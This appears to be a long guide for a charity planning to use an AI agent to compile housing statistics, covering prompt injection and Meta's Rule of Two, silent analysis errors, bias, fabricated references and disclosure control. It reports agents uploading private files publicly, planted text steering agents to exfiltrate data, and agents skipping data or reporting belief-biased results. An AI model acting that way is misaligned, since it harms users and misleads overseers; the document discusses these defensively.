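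Telling an agent to keep files private may not be enough either. The Indian Express reports that in April 2026 OpenAI gave a group of agents a workbook to complete using only local files. The agents had trouble sharing files, so one of them uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link. The charity's safest course is to run its agent on a computer that holds no client records, because then the agent cannot leak them.

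### Text that contains instructions

A language model receives both its instructions and the pages it reads as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Prompt injection is text in a page or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. An attacker can plant such text to make the agent send out private files or do something else its owner never asked for. Meta's security framework, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), calls prompt injection a fundamental and unsolved weakness of all large language models.

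Such text doesn't have to be malicious. A council might write at the top of its spreadsheet, "These figures replace those for March. Please update your records." An agent might take this as an order to rewrite the March bulletin.

The charity can instruct its agent to pass any such note to an analyst and never act on it. This helps with honest notes, but an agent that mistakes a planted sentence for an order may also disregard the charity's instruction. The charity therefore has to limit what a misled agent can do.

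### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's framework sets such limits by looking at three properties of an agent:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input, such as web pages or emails from strangers;
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change something, such as a file or a web page, or communicate with the outside world.

Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If an agent needs all three, a person has to approve its actions or the developer has to provide another reliable check.

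Meta explains the reasoning with an imaginary email assistant. A spam message contains instructions to collect the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. The attack works only if the assistant reads the spam, can open the inbox and can send mail. The developer can prevent it by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, keeping it away from real private data, or having a person approve each message to an unfamiliar address.

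In the council example, much depends on how the agent is set up. Web pages count as untrustworthy input under Meta's definition, so the agent has property A throughout.

| Set-up | B: sensitive access | C: outside action | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before posting rights:** separate computer, listed pages only | No | Hardly any | Can run alone |
| **Before posting rights:** analyst's laptop with client files, open web access | Yes | Yes | Needs supervision |
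| **After posting rights:** login that can edit the whole website | Yes | Yes | Needs supervision |
| **After posting rights:** login that can only add a new bulletin | Arguably no | Yes | Can arguably run alone |

The agent on the laptop needs supervision even though it cannot post anything. Meta counts filling in forms and requesting arbitrary web addresses as outside actions, because either can send data out. Running the agent on a separate computer and restricting which addresses it can reach removes the problem without requiring a person to approve its actions.

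Once the agent can post, the charity could split the work into two sessions. The first reads the councils' pages and fills in the table. The second starts without the first session's text in its memory, reads only the table and posts the bulletin. Meta's rule allows this, but planted text could still reach the second session if the table has a column for councils' notes. The charity can prevent that by having the table accept only whole numbers.

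Even then, the numbers may be false. The rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's response, which Meta lists among the "lower consequence outcomes". That ranking makes sense for a company worried about stolen data, but a wrong total is one of the worst things the charity's agent could produce. The agent in the last row of the table arguably satisfies the rule and could still publish a false headline figure on its own. The charity needs someone to approve the bulletin whether or not the rule requires it.

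The rule also assumes that the danger comes from an attacker. Published accounts of the Census case mention no planted text or private data. Those agents could read the web and act on it, so they had two of the three properties and apparently could have run unsupervised under the rule. The agents that posted users' images probably had all three, so they would have needed supervision.

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram of the rule that labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe". This is a stronger claim than Meta's. Meta intends the rule only to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and warns that an agent within the rule can still make mistakes or have too many privileges. Evoke Security (2025), a company with an interest in selling protection, calls the rule a good starting point but not enough. It advises organisations to map and assess every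 data source, agent and tool in a workflow.

For agents with all three properties, the rule usually requires human approval. Meta admits that approval can fail if a user confirms a warning blindly. The rule is most useful to the charity as a reason to redesign a job before adding approvals.

### What the charity's agent may do alone

| Action | Oversight | How the charity enforces it |
|---|---|---|
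| Read and download the listed public pages | Runs alone | Software opens only listed addresses, with a pause and a monthly ceiling |
| Copy a council's note or instruction into a log | Runs alone | The log goes to an analyst, and no other program acts on it |
| Use a new source | Needs approval | Only an analyst can add an address to the list |
| Log in to a website | Needs approval | The agent holds no passwords until an analyst supplies one with narrow rights |
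| Submit a form | Needs approval | Software blocks forms until an analyst releases one |
| Store personal records | Needs approval | A scan locks suspicious files |
| Use credentials found online, or get round a refusal | Never | Software blocks log-ins and unlisted addresses |
| Upload a council's file to another website | Never | Software blocks uploads |

Some council websites show a table only after the visitor picks a month from a menu. An analyst can approve the agent's use of that menu once, and the agent can then use it every month. This should keep the number of approvals small. In most months, the analyst might have to review only one or two new web addresses and perhaps a locked file.

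These approvals call for an analyst's judgement on whether a new website really belongs to a council, whether its terms allow copying, and whether the charity has a good reason to keep a record. But no reviewer can usefully approve two requests a second, and someone who reads the log the next morning cannot undo an upload that strangers have already copied. Permissions are better for enforcing the list of addresses and the request ceiling, and for controlling passwords and uploads, because they work at the agent's speed and aren't affected by fatigue.

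Permissions can be set incorrectly too. Before the first real run, the charity should have the agent try to open an unlisted page and upload a dummy file, and check that the software blocks both attempts.

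## Cleaning and analysing data: errors that raise no alarm

Once the agent has saved the councils' files, the main danger in steps 3 to 8 is a wrong figure that looks normal. Blocking uploads and unlisted websites does not prevent such errors.

Even a low error rate matters with 200 figures. If the agent gets each figure wrong 1 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. In the other 87 per cent of months, at least one figure is wrong. Many of these errors would be too small to matter, but the headline depends on 40 of the figures, and the chance of an error among those is 33 per cent. To reduce the chance of any wrong figure to 5 per cent, the agent would have to get no more than about one figure in 3,900 wrong.

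Real errors often cluster. For example, an agent that opens last month's file gets all five of a council's figures wrong at once. Bad months are then rarer than if errors were independent, but each contains more errors.

### How each operation can fail silently

Some councils print "<5" in place of a small count, to protect the people it describes. If 12 councils do this for rough sleepers and the agent enters 0 for each, the regional total could be up to 48 too low. If it drops the "<" and enters 5, the total is at least 12 too high. Agents make similar errors when they write programs to extract values from text. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the word MALE in patient data that also matched the end of FEMALE, so the agent recorded the wrong gender.

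A difference in definition can change the total even if the agent copies every figure correctly. Suppose the number of households in temporary accommodation again falls from 9,100 to 9,000, but one council starts to count households in hostels, which adds 160. The total becomes 9,160, and the bulletin reports a rise that did not happen. An analyst who compared all 200 figures with their sources would find no mistake, because the only sign of the change is a footnote in that council's file. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes a model that selects patients by the date of a visit when the study needs the date of diagnosis.

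To join two tables, a program matches their rows on a shared value, such as a council's name. A common type of join keeps only the rows that match. If one table has "Northford" and the other has "Northford Borough Council", the program drops that council without an error message. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent losing a whole year of data in a join like this. Another agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side but did not specify which rows belonged together, so the program paired every row in one ranking with every row in the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five.

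How an agent handles a missing council can shift the total by hundreds of households. Suppose a council that had 300 of last month's 9,100 households publishes nothing this month, while the other 39 councils report 8,700 between them.

| Treatment of the missing council | Regional total | Change since last month |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 8,700 | −400 |
| Fill in the average of the other 39 | 8,923 | −177 |
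| Carry last month's count forward | 9,000 | −100 |

The total for the 39 councils that reported in both months fell from 8,800 to 8,700, so most of the drop in the first row comes from the missing file. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that dropping incomplete records can change which population an analysis represents.

A poor choice of method can also look reasonable. Ma and colleagues describe a failure in which each book's average rating is averaged, instead of the ratings themselves. The charity's agent could make the same mistake with rates. If a council of 1,000 households has 20 in temporary accommodation and a council of 99,000 has 495, their rates are 20 and 5 per thousand. The average of the two rates is 12.5, but the rate for both areas together is 5.15.

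Finally, a summary can turn a technical fault into a false statement. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a case from an agent system in daily use. A logging fault had put an error page where the news should have been. The model wrote a confident report about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened. The system sent the report to the user as a routine digest, and no automatic test caught the error.

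### How often data-analysis agents get it wrong

When agents fail, they often give no sign of it. Yan and colleagues examined 580 runs in which DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly checks its own work, scored zero. In 405 of them, or 70 per cent, the agent delivered a wrong result that looked normal, without reporting a problem.

Researchers measure overall accuracy with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with known answers. In October 2026, Sourati, Liu and colleagues tested seven models, including the newest from OpenAI and Anthropic, on five benchmarks (*Same Context, Different Agents*). The table gives three of their results alongside two from other studies. RADAR, in the last row, is an agent that Yan and colleagues built around automatic checks.

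| Benchmark | Tasks | Highest score in the study | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| KramaBench | 104 questions about large collections of irregular files | 82% (Claude Opus 5.5) | Sourati and colleagues |
| DataClaw | 492 business questions about untidy company tables and policy documents | 72% (GPT-6 Astra) | Sourati and colleagues |
| HybridDeepResearch | 380 questions that link a database with web pages | 69% (GPT-6 Astra) | Sourati and colleagues |
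| Data Agent Benchmark | 104 questions across several databases with inconsistent data | 57% (GPT-5.5) | Ma and colleagues |
| DABstep, hard tasks | About 380 questions, mostly on card-payment fees | 47% (RADAR with DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | Yan and colleagues |

Agents have improved quickly on KramaBench, but the strongest models still get almost one question in five wrong. The best agent in earlier published work scored 56 per cent. The strongest models now also do better than human participants, who scored 77 per cent, although the studies tested models and people under different conditions.

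Scores on DABstep depend heavily on the system around the model. The best model answered 14.55 per cent of the hard questions when the benchmark appeared, according to *DABstep* (2025). *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) puts credible named entries on the public leaderboard at roughly 20 to 26 per cent. The difficulty lies in the manual that explains the fees. An agent that reads only the table structure and writes sensible code gets "a clean, wrong number". Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard* no longer accepts validation requests because a second version of the benchmark is due.

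Specialised systems have much higher published scores. *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (2026) reports 94.67 per cent on an older, 54-question version of the Data Agent Benchmark, where a reference agent using Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.51. The higher figure comes from the system's own developers and does not carry over to the 104-question version. A charity that connects a general-purpose model to a folder of council files should expect results closer to those in the table.

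The same model can also do well in one setting and badly in another. GPT-5.5 was the best of three models that Ma and colleagues tested, each in a different harness. In the plain harness that Sourati and colleagues used, it scored only 22 per cent on KramaBench, because it answered 89 per cent of the questions without opening a file, although its instructions told it to compute answers from the data. Across all seven models in that study, answers were right 7 per cent of the time when the agent used no tools and 44 per cent of the time when it did.

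The studies seem to disagree about why agents fail once they do look at the data. Sourati and colleagues attribute 40 per cent of wrong values to the wrong slice of data, 26 per cent to misused documents or web pages, and only 9 per cent to computation. Ma and colleagues attribute 57 per cent of wrong answers to faulty implementation, 31 per cent to a bad plan and 11 per cent to the wrong data. Part of the difference probably comes from how the teams define their categories. If an agent opens the right table but filters the wrong rows, Sourati and colleagues count that as the wrong slice, whereas Ma and colleagues could count it as a bad plan or faulty code. Ma and colleagues had also damaged much of their data on purpose, which makes extraction harder. Both teams used language models to sort the failures, and a human who checked 30 cases agreed fully with the model's labels in only 20. Still,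 neither study suggests that arithmetic is the main reason agents fail.

Having a second model check the work is a weak safeguard against these mistakes. In one set-up, Sourati and colleagues had a verifying agent accept each result or send it back. It approved 87 per cent of the wrong answers from the three strongest models.

### Correct code and contestable results

An analysis can be free of bugs and still depend on a choice that another competent analyst would have made differently. Social scientists showed this with human analysts before anyone tested it with agents. In one study, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. In another, 73 teams studied a question about immigration policy, and their estimates varied widely.

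*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) repeated the exercise with agents. It used three datasets, including the one on referees, and ran four models from 2025 4,946 times in total. Each agent received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then chose how to clean the data and which statistical model to fit. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. The accepted analyses still disagreed. For example, some found a positive effect and others a negative one when testing whether watching television news weakens the link between people's ideology and their policy views.

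Bertran and colleagues also changed the wording of the task. Some prompts called the hypothesis implausible, some called it plausible, and others told the agent to look for supporting evidence. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under the prompt that pushed hardest for confirmation than under the most sceptical one. The auditor rejected 57 per cent of the runs under that confirmation-seeking prompt, against 23 per cent under the neutral one. These rejections narrowed the gap in support but did not close it. Just calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

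Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving an agent a belief can be enough to bias the conclusion it reports. They gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds, saw the results as it went, and picked one to report. The agents tended to report conclusions that matched the beliefs they had been given. On immigration, the gap between the two groups was 72 per cent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Some of it remained even when the data had been shuffled to remove any real relationship.

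The two studies may differ because Miao and colleagues required every agent to try 100 models, which gave the agents' beliefs many chances to influence the result. Their record of the rounds supports this. The two groups' results were almost identical in the first round and moved apart as the agents reacted to what they found. When simple models showed immigration slightly reducing support for welfare, an agent with anti-immigration views took this as evidence. An agent with the opposite view attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Either response is defensible. The final choice of which model to report widened the gap.

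Reviewing the finished analyses did little to expose this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 per cent of the 160 analyses. Panels of three human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and in 78 per cent of these a majority of the panel found no major error. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen method, as readers of a published paper would, but not the 99 alternatives.

Adding up 40 counts involves fewer choices than fitting a statistical model, but the charity still has to decide how to treat the missing council. It can try every reasonable option and check whether the conclusion changes. Here the total falls under all three treatments, so the bulletin can safely report a fall, but the size of the fall ranges from 100 to 400 depending on the treatment. Miao and colleagues propose a formal version of this check. Agents produce many plausible analyses of the same data, and the "m-value"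 is the share with a result at least as extreme as the reported one. When they applied it to the human immigration study, 13.5 per cent of the reported analyses had results among the most extreme 5 per cent of the agents' analyses.

### What to approve before anyone sees the results

The growing gap between the agents suggests that an analyst should approve the definitions, exclusions and method before an agent calculates anything. If the analyst chooses the rule for missing councils after seeing the totals, their hopes for the result can influence the choice. A housing charity, for example, might look harder for a fault in a figure that fell than in one that rose. An agent that knows what the charity campaigns for could do the same, and a reviewer of the finished bulletin would see only a reasonable rule.

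Scientists call such an advance analysis plan a preregistration when they file it publicly before a study. The charity's version could fit on one page:

- **Definition:** households in temporary accommodation on the last day of the month, including those in hostels.
- **Missing councils:** a council that has published nothing by the 20th counts as missing, and the bulletin names it.
- **Comparison:** the change since last month covers only councils that reported in both months.
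- **Hidden counts:** the agent enters "<5" as 2, and the bulletin says so.
- **Revisions:** a council's corrected figure replaces the old one in the charity's data, but an analyst decides whether to change a published bulletin.

A plan that names only the quantity to calculate is not enough. Bertran and colleagues fixed that quantity in advance and still got conflicting results, and Miao and colleagues found a similar gap between beliefs when they did the same. A fuller plan may work better. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the referee study and let them depart from it if they saw a reason to. The new estimates clustered around the team's original result. This is only one example, but it suggests the plan should cover exclusions and method as well as the quantity to calculate.

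However, detailed guidance can make agents less likely to check the data. Sourati and colleagues gave agents an accurate written description of the data, with an instruction to verify every entry. The description helped weaker models, but the three strongest sometimes relied on it and stopped looking at the data. In the runs where this happened, their accuracy fell from 68 to 31 per cent, although their average over all tasks barely changed. The charity should therefore have a program check the log to confirm that the agent opened all 40 files.

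When a case falls outside the plan, the agent should stop after step 5, before it calculates the regional total at step 6. The analyst can then decide how to treat a doubtful count without knowing how the decision will affect the headline. If the charity later finds a flaw in the plan, it can change the plan for future months and calculate the current month under both the old and new versions.

### What code checks better than a person

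Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, Public Health England left 15,841 positive Covid-19 tests out of its daily figures, an error that a simple count of records could have caught. Laboratories had sent their results as plain text files, which can be any length. The agency loaded them into an old Excel format that holds at most 65,536 rows, and because each case took up several rows, one spreadsheet had room for only about 1,400 cases. The remaining cases never reached the agency's system. The people who tested positive had received their results, but contact tracers started late on thousands of cases.

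The published totals looked plausible, so reading them more carefully would not have revealed the problem. A program that compared the number of records in each laboratory file with the number in the spreadsheet would have found it the first time a file was too long. Such a program can run on every file every day, and the charity can use the same approach.

| Automatic check | What it catches | What it misses |
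|---|---|---|
| Each of the 40 councils appears exactly once after every join | A lost or repeated council | An old file from the right council |
| The total is the same before and after the merge | Rows lost or repeated in the merge | Figures that were already wrong |
| Every figure appears in the saved file | Invented figures | A figure from the wrong line |
| Every figure lies in a range based on past months | Large slips, some wrong units | Small errors |
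| The notes in each file match last month's | An announced change of definition | An unannounced one |
| A second run on the same files gives the same totals | Double counting, unstable choices | An error the agent makes every time |

Such checks catch mechanical errors better than poor choices. Yan and colleagues' RADAR tests some operations before they run. It rejects a merge that does not specify which rows belong together, and a search for "United States" in a column whose complete list of values contains only "USA" and "Canada". Over 1,054 tasks, RADAR made 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for DS-STAR. Mistakes in transforming data fell from 12.4 to 3.7 per cent of the results delivered, but wrong scope or selection, the most common error, fell only from 17.6 to 15.6 per cent. RADAR also explores files differently, so the checks do not account for the whole improvement.

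*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that language models write different analyses even when the prompt and settings stay the same, and recommends many runs with models from at least two companies. If two runs disagree, the analyst knows to investigate. Agreement is weaker evidence that the analysis is right, because runs can repeat the same mistake. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that an agent that misreads a task tends to produce nearly the same wrong solution every time. Different models also shared many of their silent failures.

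The charity could avoid small changes of method from month to month by having the agent write a program once and reuse it. But *ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026) shows that a program that works once may fail later. Eleven models wrote programs for 40 recurring data tasks. In a single run on fixed data, 86 to 100 per cent of each model's programs passed. Kothari then reran them with the same records arriving late, twice or out of order, or after a crash. Among the programs that had passed, the share that now failed silently ranged from 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 79 per cent for Mistral's Codestral. The models generally had more trouble with repeated records than with records in the wrong order.

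A warning in the prompt cut one model's silent failures from 48 to 10.5 per cent, but its crashes rose from 9 to 37 per cent. The charity benefits from this trade-off because a crash only delays the bulletin. Before relying on a reusable program, an analyst should feed it one council's file twice and another council's file a month late, then check the totals.

### Leaving the calculation to established software

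Another way to reduce silent errors is to give the language model less to do. *Responsible AI in Official Statistics with Cantabular* (2026), a conference abstract about a project by the software company Cantabular, describes a model that only translates a person's question into a formal query. Established statistical software then does the calculation and disclosure control. The same query therefore always gives the same result, and a statistician can inspect the query. The abstract promotes the company's approach and reports no error rates.

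A result on DABstep gives the idea some support. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) describes an agent that an automated process repeatedly rewrote, moving much of the calculation out of the model and into a large fixed program. The rewritten agent answered 286 of 300 questions correctly. The researchers believe that moving the calculation contributed most to this score, but the process also made other changes, and it improved the agent using the same pool of questions on which the agent was tested.

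Fixed software cannot correct a model's mistake in translating a question into a query. If someone asks how many homeless households the region has, the model might query the households that councils accepted as homeless this month, or those in temporary accommodation. The software would count either group correctly. Computation caused only 9 per cent of the wrong values that Sourati and colleagues examined, so most of the risk would remain in the choice of data. The user should see the query in plain words next to the answer, for example "households in temporary accommodation on 30 September, 39 of 40 councils".

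The bulletin includes the same five totals every month, so the charity can use a short script instead of a model to add the columns and apply the plan's rule for missing councils. The agent is still useful for finding files, reading their different layouts and noticing new footnotes.

### Reviewing the exceptions

With a plan and automatic checks in place, the analyst reviews a list of exceptions each month. For each one, the agent should supply the figure, last month's figure, the relevant part of the saved file and the rule that raised the flag. *Agentic AI in Research*, guidance from Harvard's Kempner Institute, recommends linking every reported number to the record behind it and having people read the code, because code can do something different from what the text claims. In an example from *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, the model left out trial accounts according to the explanation,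 but its query included them. The charity's bulletin could likewise describe a total as excluding hostels when the script included them.

Some exceptions take longer to resolve than others. If a count has doubled, the analyst can open the file and see within two minutes whether the agent read the wrong line. A new footnote about hostels may require a phone call to the council and a decision about whether earlier months are still comparable. If the council can supply its figure on the old definition, the analyst can compare that with earlier months. Otherwise the charity can leave the council out of this month's comparison and explain why in the bulletin.

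## Publishing figures and text

After the agent posts the bulletin at step 9, the charity can correct its own page but has no control over copies. Suppose the bulletin uses the figure from the misread PDF, 9,310 households in temporary accommodation instead of 9,000. A local newspaper reports a rise that afternoon, and the next morning a councillor quotes the newspaper in a budget debate. The charity corrects its page six days after publication. By then the council may have voted, and the councillor, who never read the charity's page, has no reason to check it for a correction.

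AI assistants make it even harder for a correction to reach readers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, points out that a figure can lose its reference period or revision footnote when people get it from a chatbot. It cites a test in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted research articles 30 times each and never mentioned a retraction. The test did not cover official statistics, but the OECD thinks outdated figures could keep circulating in the same way.

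### Invented references in official documents

Because a language model writes references by predicting likely words, it can combine a real journal and a real researcher with a title that nobody ever wrote. ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy* cites a study in Nature that found at least one possibly invented reference in more than 2.5 per cent of academic papers from 2025, up from 0.3 per cent in 2024. The problem may have eased since then. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (November 2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past".

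Invented references have also appeared in several official documents. People approved or published all of these documents, so the cases are evidence of how a sign-off can fail. We can't use them to estimate how often an agent would make the same mistake alone.

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy in March and April 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it because it cited fictitious sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). At least 6 of the draft's 67 academic references were to fake articles in real journals, and the journals' editors confirmed that the articles were fake.

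Malatsi said he had given his department robust feedback on the draft from the first version onwards (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*). But he told Parliament that nobody had disclosed the use of AI, and that the department learned of the invented references from the news site News24 (iAfrica, *Malatsi Tells Parliament Department Only Caught AI-Hallucinated Citations After Media Exposé*). He now hopes to bring a new draft to Cabinet by March 2027, a delay of almost a year caused by a handful of references.

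Around the same time, South Africa's Home Affairs department suspended two officials over invented references in another Cabinet-approved document, a white paper on citizenship and immigration (TechCentral's *Two more officials suspended over AI policy debacle* (2026)). News24 found more than 100 invented references, according to iAfrica's *Two Senior South African Officials Identified in AI Hallucination Probe*. The text cited none of them, so a program that compares the reference list with the text would have flagged every one.

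ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had experts look at its work and still published faulty references. In one of two reports from late 2025, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, citing Der Spiegel. Some of the 26 may be links that broke for ordinary reasons, but one supposed Microsoft address contained the name APT29 for a Russian hacker group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, which suggests the address was invented. ENISA said it had let AI make "minor editorial revisions".

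Judging by its date, one of the two reports was the agency's annual overview, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*. In it, Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) thank several expert networks for "feedback and validation". The experts probably concentrated on the account of cyberattacks, while the researchers who found the faults clicked on the links.

In Australia, the client noticed a warning sign before publication. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system that automates welfare penalties. On 1 July 2025, three days before the final report was due, DEWR sent Deloitte a list of "initial formatting issues", which included dead links in footnotes 1 and 9. Deloitte had one day in the timetable to fix formatting. Dead links are a typical sign of invented sources, though these two sources may have been real.

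Deloitte's 237-page report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) cited research papers that did not exist and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at Sydney University, became suspicious when he read that a professor of constitutional law had written a book far outside her field. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) found that the corrected version dropped more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte knew that using AI carried risks. A Department of Finance document records that it discussed using generative AI with DEWR and wrote a proposal setting out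 risks and ways to reduce them.

It is unclear what checks the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health went through before the US government published it in May 2025. The report had 522 references, according to KEYT. NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* reported that seven did not appear to exist. PolitiFact counts four of the seven as nonexistent and three as real papers that the report misdescribed. Officials would not say whether they had used AI, but the Washington Post found "oaicite", a marker associated with OpenAI's tools, in dozens of footnotes (Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*).

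### Which checks would have found them

Simple checks exposed these references. NOTUS's reporters searched for titles, read journals' tables of contents, tried the links and emailed the supposed authors. A search for one title returned only the MAHA report itself.

A reviewer might open only a sample of the references. The last column of the table gives the chance that a random sample of 20 would include at least one faulty reference.

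| Document | Faulty references | Check that would have found them | Chance with a sample of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy | At least 6 of 67 | Look up each article in the journal's table of contents | 89% |
| ENISA report | 26 of 492 | Open every link | 67% |
| Deloitte report | More than a dozen | Look up each paper, book and judgment | Total unknown |
| MAHA report | 7 of 522 | Search for each title | 24% |

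Checking a sample of the references would probably have been enough in South Africa, but it would probably have missed the faults in the MAHA report. A person would need more than 17 hours to check all 522 references at two minutes each. A program can test every link and search for every title much faster, and a person can then check the ones that fail.

Such a program cannot check whether a real source supports the sentence that cites it. The White House replaced all seven MAHA references within hours, and at least 18 citations changed in total, according to NOTUS. One replacement was a real study by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers, which the report cited for a claim about treating children. Cuijpers told NOTUS that the study covered adults. A person has to compare the source with the sentence to find an error like this.

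Sometimes the best check is to ask the people concerned. *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the consultancy KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in June 2026 after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others disputed the report's claims about their use of AI. An email to each organisation before publication could have prevented this.

A month earlier another consultancy, EY, had withdrawn a study that cited a nonexistent McKinsey report (The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*). GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, found the error and warned that such studies mislead later researchers. Such studies could also mislead an agent that treats a document as reliable because a well-known firm published it.

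### Corrections that hide the error

Several of these publishers corrected their documents without making clear what had been wrong. DEWR (2025) described its changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", although the new version also removed the made-up quotation from a judge. DEWR had warned Deloitte in a letter that the errors risked undermining the report's substance and credibility. ENISA (2025) described the changes to its November report as fixes to "some broken links and typos". The White House marked its first corrections to the MAHA report but stopped doing so as reporters found more errors. Someone who had already quoted one of these documents could not tell from such notes whether their quotation was still sound.

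South Africa's minister was more open about the reason but slow to make the withdrawal official. The notice, which ITWeb quotes, is dated 12 June, almost seven weeks after his announcement and two days after the original deadline for public comments.

### Figures that identify people

Disclosure control has to happen before publication. If a figure identifies someone, the publisher can't fix the mistake by replacing it, as it could with an invented reference, because readers may already have seen it.

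Suppose one county in the charity's region has three councils. Councils A and B report 9 and 8 people sleeping rough, while council C prints "<5" in place of 3. The agent finds an exact county total of 20 on another website and adds it to the bulletin.

| | True count | Exact total | Second count hidden | Rounded total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Council B | 8 | 8 | Hidden | 8 |
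| Council C | 3 | <5 | Hidden | <5 |
| County | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20, to the nearest 5 |

With the exact total, anyone can work out that council C has 20 − 9 − 8 = 3 rough sleepers. The usual remedy is to hide a second count, here council B's, but B publishes its 8 on its own website, so readers could still do the subtraction. Rounding the total works better. A total of "20, to the nearest 5" could be anything from 18 to 22, so council C could have anywhere from 1 to 5, which adds nothing to the "<5" it has already published.

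The charity's analysis plan also avoids the problem by having the agent enter "<5" as 2. The total is then 19, and subtraction gives only the charity's estimate. If the agent used the exact figure instead, the bulletin would be more accurate, but readers could work out the true count by subtraction.

A count of 3 can reveal private information when combined with another table. If the other table shows that all three people are in drug treatment, anyone who recognises one of them learns something about that person's health.

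### How secure research centres check results

Statistical offices and universities run secure research centres, where approved researchers can analyse confidential records but cannot take results away until trained staff have checked them. Many centres use two checkers. Checkers look for counts below a threshold, often 10, and for business totals that one large firm dominates. They also consider whether a reader could uncover confidential information by subtracting the new table from an older one. If they see only an average, they may have to ask how many people it is based on.

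In 2023, the British project SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) developed software that runs the routine tests when a researcher creates a table. The researcher adds a short prefix to the usual command. The software uses the underlying records to count the people behind each cell, then marks the table as passing, failing or needing review. The researcher can then hide the unsafe cells or write a justification for keeping them. A human checker sees the table with the test results and any justification, and decides whether to release the table.

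SACRO leaves this decision to a person because the same number can be safe in one table and revealing in another. Readers learn nothing new from a zero for children in a table of pensioners, but a zero for pupils who passed an exam at a named school reveals that every pupil failed.

Checking is harder when an agent publishes many linked tables. Suppose one reader asks for the number of households in temporary accommodation in a council area and gets 310. Another asks for the same count excluding families with five or more children and gets 309. Both numbers are far above the threshold, but subtracting one from the other reveals that there is exactly one such family.

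To find such cases, someone has to compare each new table with all the earlier ones. Ten tables make 45 pairs and 100 tables make 4,950, without counting combinations of three or more, or tables from other organisations. Software can do many of these comparisons, but only for tables it has access to. It is simpler for the charity to have a person approve a fixed set of tables in advance. The agent can then fill in those tables every month but cannot create new ones at a reader's request.

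### News stories without an editor

Some publishers have deliberately removed the sign-off. The Associated Press, a news agency, began automating stories about company earnings in 2014. A financial data firm supplies the figures, and software inserts them into sentence patterns that people have set in advance. Output rose from about 300 stories a quarter to about 3,000. Editors checked the stories at first, then let the software publish most of them directly.

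Investors act on these stories. *Capital market effects of media synthesis and dissemination* (Blankespoor, deHaan and Zhu, 2018) found that trading increased in companies that AP had started to cover this way. An error can therefore cost readers money before anyone corrects it.

In July 2015 one of AP's automated stories reported that Netflix's share price had fallen by 71 per cent since the start of the year, although shareholders had more than doubled their money. Netflix had just split each share into seven, and the software did not adjust for the split. If a share doubles in value and then splits into seven, each new share costs two-sevenths of the old price, which looks like a fall of 71 per cent. A test that flagged any change above 50 per cent would have sent this story to an editor.

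AP's experience with template software does not show that a language model can safely publish without an editor. Template software can insert a wrong number, but unlike a language model, it cannot invent a court judgment or add its own explanation for a fall in profits.

### Earthquake stories and warnings

Quakebot, a program at the Los Angeles Times, turns alerts from the US Geological Survey (USGS) into short news stories. In June 2017 it reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara that had happened in 1925. Researchers had corrected the old earthquake's location in a database, which set off a new alert with a date in 2025. A rule rejecting alerts with future dates would have stopped the story. Later Quakebot stories carry a note that an editor reviewed them before publication. The delay for review does little harm, because a news story about an earthquake is still useful a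 few minutes later.

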